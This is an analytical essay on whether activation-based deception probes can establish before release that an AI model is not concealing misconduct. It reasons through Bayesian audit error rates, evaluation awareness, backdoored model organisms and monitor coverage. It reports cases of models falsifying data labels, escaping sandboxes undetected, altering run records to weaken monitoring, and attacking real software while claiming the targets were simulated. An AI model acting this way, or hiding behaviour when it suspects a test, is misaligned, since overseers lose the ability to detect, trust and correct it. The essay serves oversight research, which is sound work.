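Before a release, a developer can run a deception probe over thousands of test conversations to find out whether the new model hides misconduct from its testers. The developer is then judging a single case, the model as a whole, so it needs a rule, fixed in advance, for combining the flags into one result. For example, it might raise an alarm only if the probe flags more than 2% of the conversations.

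Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model conceals misconduct, and that the audit raises an alarm for 80% of concealing models and 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would conceal misconduct and 950 would not. The audit would raise an alarm for 40 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, so the chance of concealment after an alarm is 40 in 135, or about 30%. It would raise no alarm for the other 10 concealing models and 855 honest ones, so the chance of concealment without an alarm is 10 in 865, or about 1.2%.

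The 5% is a judgement because nobody can randomly sample models the way they can sample exchanges to estimate how many are harmful. The table shows how much the results depend on this figure.

| Chance of concealment before the audit | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

A sceptic who starts at 20% is still at about 5% after a silent audit, which is where the developer started.

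Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what can go into such a judgement. The company argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and its alignment assessment. The first three could support a starting figure like the 5%. The assessment is the kind of evidence an audit produces, so a developer that has already lowered its starting figure because of a clean assessment can't count the same results again as an audit that found nothing.

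### Thousands of transcripts from one model

An audit of 10,000 conversations looks like a large sample, but all of them come from the same model, and a single cause can make the probe miss in every one. Let u be the share of concealing models on which the probe never works, perhaps because they behave well in any test. For the rest, let q be the chance that one transcript exposes the concealment. After n transcripts:

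chance of silence for a concealing model = u + (1 − u) × (1 − q)ⁿ

If u is 20% and q is 0.1%, the chance that the probe flags nothing is 49% after 1,000 transcripts and 20% after 10,000, and it would still be 20% after a million more.

A model can pass thousands of test runs with one prompt and still misbehave with another. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, gave GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), but in none of another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. On their own, those 20,000 runs would put the rate below 0.015% with 95% confidence, but the rate with the original prompt was 11 times that limit. The test measured behaviour,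 but a probe's flags depend on the choice of prompts in the same way.

### Error rates that nobody can measure

To measure the 80% and the 10%, a developer would need many models known to conceal misconduct and many known to be honest. Confirmed natural examples of concealment are scarce, so researchers deliberately train models to misbehave and call them model organisms. FAR.AI built one that uses the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question and denies having this habit unless the questioner gives a password. Another approves dangerous answers about bioweapons, but only when it recognises the transcript as its own.

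Suppose a developer has ten concealing models and ten honest ones, and the audit raises an alarm for eight of the concealing models and one of the honest ones. The Wilson intervals for the alarm rate run from 49% to 94% for concealing models and from 2% to 40% for honest ones. At the least favorable ends of both intervals, an alarm raises the 5% probability of concealment only to 6%, and no alarm lowers it only to 4.3%. At the most favorable ends, an alarm raises it to 74% and no alarm lowers it to 0.3%.

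Testing more model organisms would narrow these intervals, but it would not show that the organisms resemble naturally occurring cases. FAR.AI's "incidentally" model learned its habit and its denials by imitating a model that had instructions for both. A model that came to conceal something during ordinary training might represent it quite differently, which could make it easier or harder for the probe to detect. Taylor, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, leans towards harder. Taylor's personal view is that evaluators can usually find the hidden goals of models designed to have them, but may be "playing on easy-mode today".

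A developer would probably use its own earlier models as honest examples, but nobody has proved that they are honest. If the audit flags one of them, the developer can't be sure whether the alarm is false or the model had fooled everyone.

### FAR.AI's case for lie detection

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues for using lie detectors in alignment evaluations anyway. It describes a danger in which a model becomes deceptively misaligned, passes the evaluation by deceiving the evaluators, and does harm after deployment, for instance by poisoning the training data of future models. A reliable lie detector would expose the deception during the evaluation. The developer could then change the training and test again before release, so it would no longer have to get alignment right on the first attempt.

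FAR.AI thinks the alternatives are worse. A developer could try to test the model in every high-risk situation in which people will use it, but this would require extraordinarily broad coverage and a way to rule out that the model recognises the tests. The developer could also contain the model so tightly that misalignment would do little damage, but current control methods can't guarantee this with high confidence. If a language model reads the transcripts, a strong one may collude with the model it is checking, and a weak one may accept a clever excuse. A linear probe has no goals, so a model cannot persuade it to collude.

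The argument depends on strategic deception needing a consistent internal representation of the truth. FAR.AI expects this because the model has to keep its story consistent across many situations. That is plausible, but a probe still has to find the representation. FAR.AI acknowledges that a linear probe can detect only what the model encodes linearly, that developers may pick out the wrong representation, and that too little research exists on whether probes work outside their training data. A probe that ranks some kinds of lies worse than chance would be a poor tool for auditing an unfamiliar model.

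These limits explain FAR.AI's warning against relying on lie detection alone in deployment. If the detector misses a lie during testing, other evaluations may still expose the problem, but a miss in deployment can lead directly to harm.

Testing again after each change also gives a concealing model more chances to pass, which FAR.AI's argument does not account for. Suppose the developer retrains the model after every alarm and releases the first version that passes, with up to five attempts. If retraining never removes the concealment, and each audit has an independent 20% chance of missing it, a concealing model will pass within five audits 67% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of concealment only from 5% to 3.4%. The developer should therefore report how many versions it audited.

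### Internal evidence in system cards

When a developer releases a model, it describes the model's tests in a system card. Anthropic's cards include evidence from activations, although it comes from a wider set of interpretability tools than probes alone. *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment chapter in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that these tools regularly found internal representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was doing something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. In the card for Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic similarly reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user and is aware at the time that they are transgressive.

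In both cases, the internal evidence helped to interpret misconduct already visible in the model's behavior, which is easier than finding a hidden problem in a model that has behaved well. Mythos Preview also had to undergo a 24-hour period of alignment testing before Anthropic's staff could use it in agentic tools. That testing is closer to a gate, though it covered far more than activations.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic scored whether the model internally treated a situation as a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored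 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the model's card gives little idea of how this awareness changed its behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the rest of the assessment.

OpenAI uses probes differently. Its *path to astra* describes activation classifiers as a safeguard against cyber abuse that runs while people use the model. The company's case that Astra is well aligned depends on the model's behaviour and written reasoning. Because written reasoning is becoming less informative, alternatives are under investigation, and the system card mentions activation monitoring only as one of them.

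Text monitors do seem to be becoming less effective. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives details from this work. Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. These results make a good probe more valuable, but they are not evidence that one exists.

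### Models that suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this possibility may reject it, or may believe it and behave no differently. But evaluators are left with very few runs in which the model did not consider it.

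Let a be the share of concealing models that suspect they are being tested and suppress whatever the probe would have detected. The audit then raises an alarm for 10% of these models, the same rate as for honest models.

alarm rate for concealing models = (1 − a) × 80% + a × 10%

If a is 50%, the alarm rate falls to 45%, and the absence of an alarm lowers the 5% to 3.1%. If a were 96%, the alarm rate would be 12.8%, and the audit would be nearly worthless: an alarm would raise the 5% only to 6.3%, and the absence of one would lower it only to 4.9%. AISI's 96% is a share of one model's runs rather than a share of models, so it doesn't estimate a, but nothing in the published results rules out a high value.

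There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding them made it less common. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of testing in Mythos Preview's activations, then suppressed it to see whether behaviour changed (Yalvaçer, *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*). Reading activations has a clear advantage over asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test, because the question itself reveals the test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) raises this problem about earlier methods.

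Outside testers have already discounted good results for this reason. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort. Given this and a test period of only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It had reached much the same view of Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

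OpenAI tried to make its test harder to recognise by replaying 54,218 real internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 53% fewer serious misconduct flags than its predecessor, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Awareness that Astra expressed in its reasoning therefore probably does not explain the improvement, but awareness it did not express could, and a comparison based on written reasoning cannot rule that out.

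Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to carry out an attack through the software of real, uninvolved people, often reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model's reasons for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret because it could reflect either better training or the model noticing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports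 that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains why newer models did better in these tests.

### What an outside evaluator could check

If nobody can measure a model-level error rate, a developer can still make narrower claims that an outsider can try to disprove. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), of Apollo Research, propose six such claims about monitoring models inside a company in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. The claims are meant to establish whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose it properly. They don't cover containment, such as sandboxes and blocking. The first three can easily be adapted into checks on a probe.

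The developer claims that its monitors cover all internal use of the model. An evaluator can check this by comparing the sessions the probe scored with the company's records of all computation, including training runs and tests. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed one because of a similar gap in coverage.

The second claim is that monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which a model runs within the company but beyond its developers' control. An evaluator can stage such incidents and count how many the probe flags, though staged incidents raise the same doubts as model organisms.

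Many monitors are themselves language models from the same company, which could share the faults of the model they check. A probe has no goals of its own, but an agent with access to the right files could change its threshold. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own run records and weaken internal monitoring. The evaluator should therefore find out which people and AI systems can edit the probe.

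Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make: (1) training did not reward subversion, (2) strong evaluations found no tendency towards it, (3) the model never attempted it in internal use, and (4) monitors would detect subversive reasoning. Probes that flag nothing support the second and third claims only if the developer has already established the fourth.

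Checking any of this requires access that evaluators have often lacked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. By contrast, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publish the conditions and limits of their work.

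### An alarm as a reason to investigate

If an alarm means a 30% chance of concealment, most alarms are still false, so an alarm is a good reason to investigate a model but a poor reason, on its own, to abandon it. Investigators can read the flagged transcripts, repeat the tests with test awareness suppressed, and apply detectors that use other evidence.

Suppose an investigation finds clear proof in 70% of the concealing models that reach it, and mistakenly finds it in 2% of honest ones. If it finds proof, the chance of concealment rises from 30% to 94%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 11%, which is still more than twice what the developer believed before the audit. A developer that releases the model because the investigation found nothing would be ignoring an alarm that remains unexplained.

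### Whether silence should count

One argument for counting silence as evidence is consistency. In the example, the audit raises an alarm 13.5% of the time, which puts the probability at 29.6%, and stays silent 86.5% of the time, which puts it at 1.16%. The weighted average of these probabilities is the original 5% (13.5% × 29.6% + 86.5% × 1.16%). If an alarm raises the probability, silence must therefore lower it, and anyone who gives silence no weight must give alarms none either. Another argument is that a developer has to decide on some basis, and silence from a probe that could have raised an alarm is better evidence than a model's own assurance.

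The case against is that the size of the reduction depends on how often the audit misses concealing models, which is the number developers know least about. This miss rate is likely to be highest for the most capable models, which are better at recognising tests and whose misconduct would do the most harm. A company with a product to launch also has a strong incentive to assume the rate is low. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its behavioural tests. Astra never attacked a planted target in those tests, but OpenAI says that observing no failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

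Both arguments are sound, and the threshold rule reconciles them. The developer should hold the model back if the chance of concealment exceeds 1 / (1 + H), where H is how many times worse it is to release a concealing model than to hold back an honest one. Before the probe result, the chance is 5%, so the developer should hold the model back if H is above 19. A silent probe lowers the chance to 1.2%, which raises that cutoff to about 86. Silence therefore changes the decision only if H is between 19 and 86. With the pessimistic error rates from the ten-model test, silence lowers the chance only to 4.3%, and the range shrinks to between 19 and 22. If H is in the hundreds or thousands, as it could be for a model able to do catastrophic damage, a silent probe is not enough to justify release under either set of rates.

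An alarm raises the chance to 30%, so it changes the decision in a different range, when H is between about 2.4 and 19. Limited steps, such as letting a small group of staff use the model in an isolated environment, may well fall in this range, because a mistake does less damage and is easier to reverse. At 5%, the developer would take such a step without needing to count the probe's silence as evidence of safety, but would not take it after an alarm.
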